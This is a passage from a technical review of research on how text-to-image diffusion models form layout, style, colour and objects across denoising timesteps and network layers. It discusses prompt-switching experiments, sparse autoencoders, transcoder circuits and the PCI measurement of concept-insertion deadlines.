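where D_in is the average distance between images in the same style and D_out is the average distance between images in different styles. A low score means that the layer's activations group the images by style. The researchers repeated this with five objects, dropped the best and worst scores for each layer and averaged the rest.

Most layers kept a similar rank for style throughout the run. We would expect this if style is separable, because B(t) multiplies every layer's effect by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Some layers were exceptions and moved in or out of the top 30, but Cohen and colleagues considered the effect of the timestep small.

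But a ranking can't show when style forms, because the ranks would stay the same if every layer became half as sensitive to style halfway through the run. The scores also measure whether style is readable from a layer, whereas the MATTE grids test whether text can change the style. A layer might still clearly represent an oil painting style long after the prompt can no longer change that style to graffiti. So both results can be correct, even though one finds style in much the same layers throughout the run and the other finds that text affects style only early.

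The choice of layers does seem to matter. Applying a style reference to the 30 highest-ranked layers balanced style and content better than applying it to all 70. Using the lowest-ranked layers transferred less style than using randomly selected ones, and also damaged the content.

Cohen and colleagues also ranked the layers by their sensitivity to geometry, meaning the way an artist draws contours and distorts shapes. They used artists with distinctive shapes and turned everything into black ink drawings to remove colour. The most sensitive layers were in the second half of the U-Net, as were many of the style-sensitive layers. Geometry in this sense differs from MATTE's layout, which concerns pose and position.

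Another of their experiments suggests that the important period does depend on the layer. They used ControlNet, an added network that feeds an edge map into the U-Net, and shortened the period during which it was active. At the middle layers, the image changed little until this period fell to about 30% of the timesteps, then abruptly lost the map's overall structure between 30% and 10%. At the later layers, shortening the period gradually loosened the fine contours but left the broad structure intact. If the active period comes at the start of the run, as seems likely, this supports the idea that the middle layers fix the overall structure early.

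Results from other interventions don't match MATTE's schedule. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) describes copying activations from one image into the generation of another through the skip connections between the two halves of the U-Net. Doing this during the first 150 of 1000 timesteps had little effect. The first 500 timesteps determined the foreground and the last 500 determined the background.

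On MATTE's map, by contrast, the layout depends on text from the first 200 timesteps. The experiments insert different things. Copied activations contain a detailed picture, while a prompt contains only a description, so activations may be able to replace a background that text can no longer change. MATTE's map is therefore best read as showing the prompt's influence, rather than everything that can still be changed in the image.

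### Image prompts and the assumption of independence

Some methods for copying a style assume that time and layer are separable. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses IP-Adapter, an addition to Stable Diffusion that lets users supply a reference picture alongside the text. The picture enters through its own cross-attention, whose output is multiplied by a strength λ. A high λ copies the style well but often copies objects too, so a hat in the reference may appear on a girl who wasn't supposed to wear one.

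To find out when this happens, they used the reference for only part of the run. In the first 300 of 1000 timesteps, it mainly affected layout and colour. In the middle, it affected content and style, and in the last 300 it added texture and fine detail. The middle timesteps mattered most for matching the reference's style. In a separate test, the deep, low-resolution blocks copied the reference so strongly that the image often didn't match the text, while the shallow blocks matched the text well but transferred less style.

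Colour comes before style in these results, whereas MATTE's map puts them together. A reference picture carries far more information about surfaces than the words "oil painting", so it may influence the style for longer. The measure of style may also contribute to the difference, because Dong and colleagues compare images with DINO, a network that learns general image features, and copied objects may raise the score too.

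They combined the two findings by giving each timestep one weight and each block another, then multiplying them:

Λ = λ_t · λ_lᵀ

The column λ_t holds the timestep weights and the row λ_lᵀ holds the block weights, so their product is a table with a strength for each pair of timestep and block. This is the separable form again, which the researchers assumed rather than tested.

The assumption matters if a user wants to copy several attributes. Suppose that MATTE's map also applies to reference pictures, and that the user wants to copy an object and its colours but not the layout. The reference should then act on the coarse layers in stages 2 and 3, and on the moderate layers in stages 1 and 2. A single product of stage and layer weights can't do this. Stage 1 needs a weight above zero to reach the moderate layers, and the coarse layers need one to act in stages 2 and 3. The product of these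 two weights is above zero, so the reference also acts on the coarse layers in stage 1, and the layout is copied too. One solution is to add together two tables of weights, one for the object and one for the colours.

*Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) also treats timesteps and layers separately, varying the strength of a style reference over six U-Net layers in one schedule and over 50 sampling steps in another. The paper reports larger gains from the schedule over time. But a schedule with 50 settings can be adjusted much more precisely than one with six, so this result doesn't show that time matters more than layer.

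### Learning the whole grid

A method can also learn a vector for every combination of layer and timestep without deciding in advance where each attribute belongs. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) presented such a method, called NeTI, about six months before MATTE. With 16 layers and 50 sampling steps, a concept needs 800 vectors. NeTI trains a small network, with about 460,000 parameters, to output the vector for a given layer and timestep, rather than learning each vector separately.

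They compared this with networks that received only the layer, only the timestep or neither. In their sample images, only the version with both inputs reproduced the fine details of the reference object. This supports using both inputs, but it doesn't show whether timestep and layer interact, because a separable pattern would also need both.

Alaluf and colleagues got better results when the network represented nearby timesteps as similar but neighbouring layers as clearly distinct. The content a vector needs apparently changes smoothly over time but can differ sharply from one layer to the next. Tsui and colleagues found that a network can use similar calculations at neighbouring noise levels, which may explain the smooth change over time.

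To examine what the vectors had learned at different timesteps, Alaluf and colleagues also took the 16 vectors for one timestep and used them throughout a new run. The vectors from t = 999 produced the general structure and colour scheme of a teapot but not its exact pattern. Vectors from later timesteps added more specific details, but no single timestep's vectors captured everything. The early appearance of the colour scheme agrees with the findings of both ProSpect and MATTE.

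This test shows which information is useful for denoising at each timestep, but we can't infer from it alone when a new prompt would stop changing the image. Training adjusts a vector to help the model remove noise at a given timestep. At t = 999, noise hides the fine pattern, so the pattern barely affects the loss and training does little to encode it in the vector.

*Towards Highly Realistic Artistic Style Transfer via Stable Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller grid to copy painters' styles. Its method, LSAST, has one prompt vector for each combination of ten stages and three groups of layers, 30 in total. It learns them from a collection of works in one style, such as paintings by Van Gogh, and uses an edge map to preserve the structure of the photograph being restyled.

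They cite Agarwal and colleagues for the view that text controls broad structure early, detailed structure in the middle and style patterns late, and that the fine layers carry the style patterns. But Agarwal and colleagues report almost the opposite for style. In their results, style depends on the first two stages and the moderate layers, while the last stage and the fine layers have no effect.

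LSAST can work well even if the paper's explanation of it is wrong, because training can put useful information in any of the 30 vectors. The paper tests the design by removing parts of it and measuring FID against real paintings. The table gives FID for three of the seven collections and the average increase over all seven.

| Version | Van Gogh | Monet | Cézanne | Average increase in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
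| Full method | 94.17 | 130.25 | 130.28 | — |
| Same vectors at every stage | 94.46 | 130.64 | 131.16 | 0.8 |
| Same vectors in every layer group | 94.58 | 130.72 | 131.78 | 1.0 |
| One vector throughout | 96.33 | 133.34 | 132.84 | 2.4 |

Using the same vector at every timestep or in every layer makes FID slightly worse, and doing both makes it worse by more than the two separate losses combined. Varying the vector across timesteps may partly make up for not varying it across layers, and vice versa. But the differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much FID varies between training runs. None of the versions tests when style forms. One way to test this would be to restrict the learned style to the last stage and check whether it still appears.

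### Diffusion transformers

These grids all come from U-Nets, and nobody seems to have published a comparable map of timesteps and layers for a diffusion transformer. Recent work mostly covers the layers. *TexTailor* (2026) includes a block-by-block analysis of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, with prompts that specify colours, positions and numbers of objects. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) removes an artist's style or a celebrity's likeness by adding a vector to a transformer's activations. Adding it at any block from 9 to 13 works well, but the method calculates the vector only at the halfway point of denoising.

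Cohen and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They got the best results by applying the style reference to 28 of the model's 38 attention layers, or 74%, compared with 43% in SDXL. Style may be spread more evenly across a transformer's layers because they all work at the same spatial scale. But the researchers also had to change how the reference acts on the layers, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

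A MATTE-style grid would be harder to build for these models. In a U-Net, each cross-attention layer receives the text directly from the text encoder, so an experimenter can replace it in one layer without changing it in the next. In MM-DiT, each block updates the text tokens along with the image tokens and passes them on, so a new prompt inserted at one block would carry into all the later ones. To confine it to one block, the experimenter would have to process both prompts in parallel, use the second prompt's tokens only in that block, and then switch back to the first prompt's tokens. Even then, the image tokens would carry some of the second prompt's influence forward, as they do in a U-Net.

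## Reading and changing internal features at successive steps

A prompt influences a network indirectly, even when only one layer receives it. Researchers can also record the activations, the numbers that a layer computes, and change them without changing the prompt. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each visual property corresponds to a combination of them. Using combinations lets a layer with 1,280 numbers per image position represent far more than 1,280 properties, since only a few properties are present at any one position. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds these combinations.

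### Training a sparse autoencoder

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each one rewrites an activation vector x, with 1,280 numbers, as a longer vector z and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The encoder W_enc computes 5,120 scores. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the 10 or 20 largest. The decoder then adds up the matching columns of W_dec, weighted by their scores. Each column is a feature, a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary.

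Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. An extra term reactivates features that have become inactive. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, but since only a few can describe each position, training favours directions that recur in many images, such as one for grass or one for faces.

The researchers used 200,000 image captions as prompts and recorded what three cross-attention blocks added to the image representation (each block's output minus its input). One block is the U-Net's bottleneck, which works on an 8 × 8 grid, and the other two are the nearest blocks on either side, which work on 16 × 16 grids. They recorded these changes at the first, middle and last of 50 sampling steps, at about t = 1000, 500 and 0, and trained a separate dictionary of features for each block and timestep. With 20 active features, the bottleneck dictionaries account for 57% to 63%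 of the variance in the activations, so any explanation based on them is incomplete.

### Predicting where objects will be

To find out what the features represent, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 captions. A chain of vision models listed the objects in each finished image and outlined them. The researchers labeled a feature "tree", for example, if the region where it was active overlapped enough with the outline of a tree. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and set the threshold at 0.5.

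The labels can be used to predict the layout of an image before it is finished. At a given step, the researchers look up the labels of the strongest features at each position. They then use Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors so that related words lie close together, to compare these labels with a noun from the prompt. The positions whose labels match the noun make up the predicted mask for that object.

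Tinaz and colleagues tested this on 5,000 new captions. At the first step, the bottleneck features predicted the masks with an average IoU of about 0.26. If two regions of equal size have this IoU, the overlap covers about 41% of each. The predicted clean image at that step contains nothing recognisable, so they could read a rough layout from the activations well before it was visible there.

Accuracy improved by the middle step and then levelled off. It levelled off partly because the masks were scored against outlines from vision models, and those outlines were often less accurate than the masks predicted at the last step. The features also became more specific. In one image, the mask for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last.

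It's hard to judge how good an IoU of 0.26 is, because the paper doesn't compare it with a guess based on where objects usually appear. Skies are at the top of most pictures, and the main subject is often in the centre. Some features in the dictionaries were active only in a fixed corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed.

The same question arises for the branch of the network that receives an empty prompt. The researchers could also extract a rough layout from its activations at the first step, though less accurately. The only image information in that branch is the starting noise, so either the noise already favours certain places for certain objects, or the predictions partly reflect typical positions. A test could check whether the masks fit the image from the same starting noise better than they fit images generated from other starting noises with the same prompt.

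### Moving an object and adding a style

Predicting a layout from features doesn't prove that the features influence it, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the activations of the bottleneck during generation. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. With Δ as the block's output minus its input at one position, and f_c as the feature vectors labelled with the object, the change was

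Δ + β · Σ f_c inside the chosen quarter

Δ − Σ f_c everywhere else

The strength β was scaled to how active the features were at each position. The paper describes the second line as setting the object's features to zero, but this is inexact because the line subtracts a fixed amount regardless of how active the features are.

In the other experiment, they added one feature f_c at every position to change the style of the whole image:

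Δ + β · f_c

They chose features for a cartoon look, for paintings and for beach scenes. The last of these is more a subject than a style.

The table gives the results by stage, with SNRs calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. The object tests used ten objects, and the style tests used 1,000 prompts. A style edit counted as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the target by any amount.

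| Stage | SNR | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (t = 1000 to 600) | Below 0.19 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle (t = 600 to 200) | 0.19 to 3.1 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late (t = 200 to 0) | Above 3.1 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Random placement would put an object in the chosen quarter 25% of the time, so moving objects worked well only in the early stage. In the middle stage, the same intervention distorted the image but did not change the composition. In one example, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, where there was a teacup. The book stayed put, and the teacup turned into a second book. An object's identity can apparently still change after its position has settled, as in Balaji and colleagues' switch from a lemur to a lion.

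Adding a style feature early changed the composition but did not produce the style. Adding it in the middle stage gave images a cartoon look, for example, and left objects in place. Adding it late changed only minor texture. The success rates of 69% and 78% overstate the early and late effects, because a random change to the image would raise the similarity about half the time.

These results support the order "composition, then style, then texture", but the comparison between stages isn't entirely fair because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. A higher setting in the middle stage might have moved more objects, though it would probably also have distorted the images more.

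The failure to change style early in denoising may also have other explanations. The automatic labels list objects, so the researchers identified style features at the middle step partly by looking at the images that activated them most. For the other steps, they picked the features whose object labels were most similar to those of the middle-step features. A feature associated with the same objects as "painting" doesn't necessarily produce a painted look.

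The early intervention also stopped at t = 600, after which the unchanged prompt could steer the image back towards a photograph. It acted only on the bottleneck, one of the coarse layers that have no role in style according to MATTE's map. Wu and colleagues' Renaissance style needed an early prompt, so we shouldn't conclude from the bottleneck experiment that early steps don't influence style.

### Why a readable layout can still change

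The layout is readable at the first step even though an intervention can still change it, and these two findings are compatible. Tinaz and colleagues' sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished image when nobody intervenes. The activations at the first step come from the same two inputs, so it makes sense that they carry information about where objects will end up.

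The noisy image has barely changed at that point, and the layout is only a slight tendency in the denoiser's estimate. For example, the starting noise may fit a dog on the left a little better than one on the right. After one sampling step, the image fits a dog on the left very slightly better still, and the next step builds on that. Pushing the estimate towards a dog on the right at each early step prevents the original tendency from accumulating.

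The starting noise therefore selects a default among the layouts that the prompt allows, but doesn't rule out the others. By the middle of the run, many steps have built the layout into the noisy image, and changing a few activations is no longer enough to undo it. The layout is readable long before it is fixed, whereas the colour in the earlier red cat example was fixed before anyone could detect it.

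We can't tell from these experiments how strongly the starting noise biases the output towards its default. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that they needed a very strong intervention early on because information bypasses the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections, and because they left the branch with the empty prompt unchanged. A weaker intervention might have been enough if it had reached the whole network.

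### Following one feature through time

Tinaz and colleagues' dictionaries cannot show how a single feature develops during generation. Each timestep has its own dictionary, so feature 524 at the middle step has no defined counterpart at the first. Researchers can match features by their labels, but a feature labeled "dog" may activate over a vague animal-like patch at the first step, while one with the same label may respond only to fur at the last. Matching by label therefore cannot distinguish a feature that grows stronger from one that is replaced by another.

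One solution is to use the same dictionary at every timestep. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, did this for PixArt-α, with one dictionary for each of its 28 transformer layers. Activations differ a lot between high and low noise, so the method first adjusts them according to the timestep:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The scale and shift start from the values that the diffusion transformer uses to adjust its activations. The rest of the autoencoder is the same at all timesteps, so feature 524 has the same decoder direction throughout.

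The timestep adjustment reduced the reconstruction error on new data by 17% to 19%, depending on how the researchers sampled the training data. They found features for near and far regions, shadows, Rococo buildings and eagles' beaks.

The paper has less evidence on timing. When Huang and colleagues followed the features during generation, two measures of similarity changed abruptly at the timestep where contours appeared. They take this as evidence that generation proceeds from coarse to fine. But they illustrate it with a single generation and don't report when different kinds of features, such as object or style features, become active.

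Another limitation of a shared dictionary is that it describes everything present at each timestep, including what was left over from the previous one. A house feature that forms at t = 600 may stay active until the end, so its activity at t = 200 doesn't show that it formed much earlier.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to separate new information from what the network carries forward. They recorded the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps, from t = 981 to t = 1. After standardising the activations, they fitted a linear formula that predicts each activation a_i from the previous one, and subtracted the prediction:

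r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The remainder r_i is called the residual. The linear formula accounts for about 67% of the variance after the first timestep, so a dictionary would otherwise mostly describe repetition. The researchers then joined the first activation and the five residuals into one vector and trained a single sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature therefore covers the whole run, and applying the linear formula forwards again gives the feature's path through the original activations.

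Suppose a feature for a house enters between t = 801 and t = 601 and then persists. It appears at four timesteps in the raw activations, but only once in the residuals if the linear formula predicts its later course. For 64% of the features in the new dictionary, at least three fifths of the change fell within a single interval between timesteps, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on the raw activations.

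This comparison favours the new method, because it measures change relative to the same linear formula that the method uses. With simple differences between timesteps, the figures were 59% and 37%. By that measure, 45% of the features in the new dictionary changed most between t = 981 and t = 801.

### Recovering the time of a prompt switch

Yeung and colleagues tested their method on changes made at known times. They took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second at about t = 801, 601, 401 or 201. They then tried to identify when the switch happened from how the switched run's features differed from the original run's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

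| Dictionary | Same feature at all timesteps | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with the five most informative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on residuals of whole runs | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| Trained on raw activations of whole runs | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| Shared by all timesteps | Yes | 35% | 32% |
| Separate for each timestep, trained on residuals | No | 63% | 42% |

Separate dictionaries were the most accurate, but they had an advantage because each of their features belongs to one timestep, so the classifier can use the changed features to identify the timestep. They still can't track a feature across timesteps.

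The researchers also located the switch without training a classifier. They took the five features that had changed most and checked when each normally acts. This gave the right time in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the dictionary trained on raw activations. When they used the second prompt from the start, the method correctly placed the change in the first interval for 260 of the 290 pairs.

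Later switches changed the image much less. Even at the 90th percentile, the LPIPS distance in the edited region dropped from 0.63 for a switch at t = 801 to 0.04 for one at t = 201. A late switch can therefore leave a detectable trace in the activations while hardly changing the picture, so a feature that appears late doesn't necessarily matter to the result.

The method is better at showing when a change happens than what the change is. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one for houses with a lawn or driveway and a late one for necklaces on display busts. But of the eight late features the researchers selected for inspection, only the necklace feature had top images that all showed the same kind of object. Five features were also too few to tell whether an edit had changed an object, a colour or something else.

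On DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that takes class labels, Yeung and colleagues compared their dictionary with one modelled on TIDE. A classifier using five features from their dictionary identified which of three switching times had been used in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the other dictionary. Part of this lead came from the size of the change, since earlier switches alter more. Once the researchers removed that clue, the two dictionaries were about equal with five features, but theirs stayed well ahead when the classifier could use all the features.

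### Tracing which features cause others

A dictionary can show that a "red" feature is active but not which earlier features activated it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies such connections between features in FLUX.1 schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only four sampling steps. The model's first 19 blocks keep image and text tokens in separate streams, which exchange information through joint attention.

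Each stream in a block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately. The MLP isn't linear, so there is no simple rule for how a feature in its input affects a feature in its output. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder for each MLP. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, also through a small number of active features:

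z = ReLU(W_enc · x_mod + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x_mod is the input after the same kind of timestep adjustment as in TIDE. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, and each transcoder has 49,152 features.

The timestep adjustment made little difference in the image stream. In the text stream, leaving it out doubled the error in one layer and required almost five times as many active features in another. This is surprising, since noise affects the image stream directly.

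To trace a feature's causes, Mazur and colleagues run the model on one prompt and stop at one sampling step. They keep the attention weights and the scaling of the activations at the values from that run, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The input h to the chosen feature, before ReLU, is then a sum:

h = b + Σ z_s · w_s + contributions from the model's inputs + transcoder errors

Here z_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, w_s is the strength of its connection to the chosen feature, and b collects the constants. A negative product means the earlier feature suppresses the chosen one. Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features gives a graph of features that influence one another, called a circuit.

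### From the prompt to the image

The researchers built such graphs for 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature at each of the four sampling steps. The text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total contribution in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Connections between the two streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all connections. All 20 pairs changed in the same direction.

For features in layer 12, connections from the shallow text layers fell sharply over the four steps, while those from deeper text layers fell more slowly. By the last step, most connections from the image stream came from layers 0, 1 and 4 to 7. Layers 2 and 3 contributed almost nothing at any step.

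A large text share is unsurprising at the first step, when the image stream contains only noise. The 5.4% share at the last step measures only what the text stream adds directly at that step, not the prompt's total contribution to the finished picture. By then, the noisy image already contains the results of earlier text influence, which the graph counts as coming from the image.

An intervention by Mazur and colleagues supports the same pattern. They multiplied the activity of a group of text features for "cat" by −30. The cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images when they did this during the first two steps, but in none of 36 attempts when they did it during the last two. The people judging the images didn't know which intervention had produced each one.

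The researchers repeated this with features for "watercolor" on one prompt. Reversing them early removed the style, and reversing them late left the image looking the same. Tinaz and colleagues could change style only in the middle of the run, but the early steps here may cover much of their middle stage. If the four steps of FLUX.1 schnell start at evenly spaced noise levels, the first two take the image from pure noise to an SNR of 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches that ratio at about t = 355, well into Tinaz and colleagues' middle stage.

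The watercolour circuit also suggests why it is hard to say when style forms. Its graph contained features for pastel colours, light haze, steam and multicoloured objects, among others, but none for the objects in the picture. A style made of several parts needn't form at a single noise level, though Mazur and colleagues didn't measure when each part acts.

### Circuits for colour and position

Other circuits help explain why a model sometimes fails to follow a prompt. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 schnell usually generates a red one. In the graph for the image feature "red", text features linked to stop signs increased the feature's activity more than those for "white" reduced it.

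Mazur and colleagues tested this on eight prompts that ask for an unusual colour. Without intervention, 36.2% of the images had the requested colour. Reversing the "red" image feature alone raised this to 56.2%, and also reversing three text features from the graph raised it to 82.1%. Choosing the three text features by how often they were active alongside "red" instead gave 76.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that fewer images lost the object altogether (13.8% compared with 21.7%).

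For layout, the researchers found text features for "left" and "right" but no equally clear ones in the image stream. Amplifying the "right" feature and reversing the "left" one moved a red object to the right half of the image in 85% of cases. They applied this change at all four steps, so the result doesn't show when position becomes fixed.

These circuits came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, and the successful ones may not be typical. The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, identified earlier features account for 46% of the input on average, while errors account for 30%. Because the attention weights stay fixed, a graph can show what information passes from the text to the image but not why the model attends to those words.

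### Activations outside their normal range

Most of these interventions push activations far beyond their usual values. Multiplying a feature by −30 adds its opposite at 30 times the normal strength rather than just removing it, a state the model probably never encounters otherwise. The colour experiments used a multiplier of −80.

In the experiment with "left" and "right", the useful range of strengths was narrow. At a strength of 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the object moved in most images, but 59 of 80 became unrecognisable at 30. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem in TIDE by rescaling edited activations to their original length, but a vector of normal length can still be an unusual combination of features.

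Strong interventions are more informative when they fail. If reversing the "cat" features at 30 times their normal strength late in the run never removes the cat, those features almost certainly no longer affect whether it appears. Success with an equally strong intervention early in the run shows that the features can affect the cat, but their normal influence may be much smaller. General damage to the image is a less likely explanation for such successes, at least at a strength of −30, because reversing two features that the graph ranked as unimportant left all 85 images unchanged in a control experiment on reflections.

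The evidence also comes from few models. Tinaz and colleagues and Yeung and colleagues both studied the bottleneck of an early version of Stable Diffusion, so their results aren't fully independent. Tinaz and colleagues expect other designs to behave similarly because those designs have the same kind of training objective. When Mazur and colleagues repeated their timing analysis at matched noise levels, both models moved from text to image, but the prompt kept a direct influence for much longer in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium than in FLUX.1 dev. The text stream's share at the last step was 36% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and about 6% in FLUX.1 dev.

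## Measuring how late a concept can still be added

Anyone who runs a text-to-image model can change its prompt partway through, whereas changing the network's internal features requires access to its activations. Early prompt-switching tests either covered few prompts or removed the text altogether. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Sammani and colleagues presented Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI), which uses prompt switching as a systematic measurement. They applied it to about 800 concept descriptions on five models.

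### From a prompt switch to a curve

Each test uses two prompts. The base prompt leaves out the concept, as in "a realistic photo of a person", and the concept prompt includes it, as in "a realistic photo of an old person". The test then has four steps:

1. The model starts from random noise, which a number called the seed determines, and denoises with the base prompt up to a chosen timestep.
2. The experimenter switches to the concept prompt, and the model finishes the image.
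3. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the finished image, such as whether the person is a baby.
4. The experimenter repeats this for every possible switching point and for 100 seeds.

Concept Insertion Success (CIS) at a given timestep is the share of the 100 images for which the answer is yes. The researchers plot it against τ = t/1000, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. With a switch at τ = 1, the model uses the concept prompt throughout, so CIS is as high as it gets. With a switch near τ = 0, the base image hardly changes and CIS is low. They summarise the curve C(τ) with two crossing times and the width between them:

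τ50 = the smallest τ with C(τ) ≥ 0.5

τ70 = the smallest τ with C(τ) ≥ 0.7

W = τ70 − τ50

Because τ falls during generation, the smallest τ at which the switch still works is the latest moment it can be made. The crossing times are therefore deadlines, and a larger τ means that the concept must be added earlier. The paper describes a concept as "inserted early" when it has an early deadline.

For accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, τ70 is 0.58 and τ50 is 0.46. The model takes 50 sampling steps, so each step covers 0.02 on this scale. Adding an accessory to the prompt after 21 steps works about 70% of the time, and adding it after 27 steps works about half the time. Between these points, each step of delay lowers the success rate by a little over three percentage points.

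The measurement takes a lot of compute because a full curve for one seed needs 50 finished images. Even if these images share their early steps, they take about 1,300 denoising steps in total, compared with 50 for a single image. Sammani and colleagues point out that testing fewer switching points would be enough if the results are averaged over many seeds.

They chose 100 seeds after running 1,000 for some concepts and finding that larger samples made the curves only slightly more stable. For a single concept in a single context, a measured CIS of 50% still has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, so a small gap between two individual curves may be due to chance.

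### Keeping the concept out of the base image

The test works only if the base prompt doesn't already produce the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often adds mountains to landscapes unprompted, so finding one after a switch to "mountain" would be weak evidence that the switch caused it. The researchers therefore use the same vision-language model to check images generated from the base prompt alone, and discard the seeds that produce the concept.

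If too few seeds remain, they also use the concept as a negative prompt during the base phase, to steer the model away from it. Negative prompting usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the concept. Negative prompts alone didn't reliably keep the concept out, but combining them with the filter did.

The seed filter and the negative prompt probably both affect the measured deadlines. If a model usually draws mountains in landscapes, the seeds that pass the filter are unusual, perhaps producing a flat coastline that leaves little room for a peak. A negative prompt pushes the image further in that direction. Common concepts would then look harder to add than they are in a typical run, and their measured deadlines would be too early.

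Negative prompts can also have the opposite effect. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) shows examples in which a negative prompt, applied in the early steps, made the model start to generate the object it named, though the same runs without the negative prompt didn't produce that object. If this happened during the base phase of a PCI test, faint traces of the object might remain and make it easier to add. The filter wouldn't catch these traces if they were too weak to show in the finished base image.

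The deadlines also depend on guidance strength. Sammani and colleagues used the guidance settings released with each Stable Diffusion model, so these settings may explain some of the differences between models.

### How reliable is the judge?

The main judge is a small version of Qwen-VL, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters. Three other judges produced closely matching curves on six animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers also tested five prompt wordings for animals, handmade objects and common actions, and the shapes of the curves and the order of the deadlines stayed the same.

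The judges agreed less on abstract concepts. The three larger judges gave similar curves for "art", "creative" and "elegant", but the smallest gave consistently lower success rates. Judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that people would agree with them.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't measure how strongly a concept appears, so a few snowflakes and a blizzard both count as snow. Nor does it measure how much else changed, so an insertion that replaces the whole scene counts the same as one that only adds a hat. CIS shows how late a concept can be added and still appear in recognisable form. For it to appear as strongly as if it had been prompted from the start, it may have to be added earlier.

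### Which concepts have the earliest deadlines

The 800 descriptions combine roughly 100 concepts with eight contexts each, such as a river in a landscape or in a street. The concepts cover people, clothing, animals, objects, actions, materials, colours, surroundings and image styles. The five models are Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev.

The broad order was similar across the models:

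- **Earliest deadlines:** style, time of day, weather, season and colour
- **Middle:** age and gender
- **Latest among the human attributes:** accessories

Ethnicity had a later deadline than age or gender in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The table gives the average deadlines for accessories. The last column is the share of the run that can use the base prompt before the success rate drops to one half.

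| Model | τ50 | τ70 | Width | Share of run before τ50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 54% |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 47% |

Physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a τ50 of 0.69, so a user has about the first 31% of the run to add them. The two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, generally had earlier deadlines and narrower widths. But the same τ corresponds to a different noise level in these models, so this alone doesn't show that concepts form earlier in them.

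The early deadline for style contradicts the second half of the common summary, "style and detail late", but agrees with Wu and colleagues' results for a Renaissance style. The late deadline for accessories fits the summary better, if we count glasses or a necklace as detail.

The result for colour applies to one object rather than the palette of the whole picture. Sammani and colleagues group colour with global factors such as weather, but they ask the judge whether the *table* in the image has a certain colour.

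*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some evidence on global colour by estimating entropy, a measure of how uncertain an attribute still is, at each noise level in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The uncertainty about "with blue walls" and "in black and white" fell early and quickly. It fell more slowly for a cat or a window. The paper shows only four attributes, but its method doesn't depend on a judge looking at finished images, so its agreement with methods that do is useful.

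*Not All Steps Matter* (2026) also finds that timing depends on the kind of concept. It measures how strongly 36 concepts register in the cross-attention layers over 30 sampling steps. The signal faded at different rates for the paper's three categories of content, object and style. The signal was also concentrated in a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer. Five of the 128 heads carried 23% of the signal for content, 22% for objects and 18% for style, compared with 3.9% if all heads contributed equally. Style thus seems to be spread a little more widely through the network, as in the layer experiments of Voynov and colleagues.

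### Adding something or replacing it

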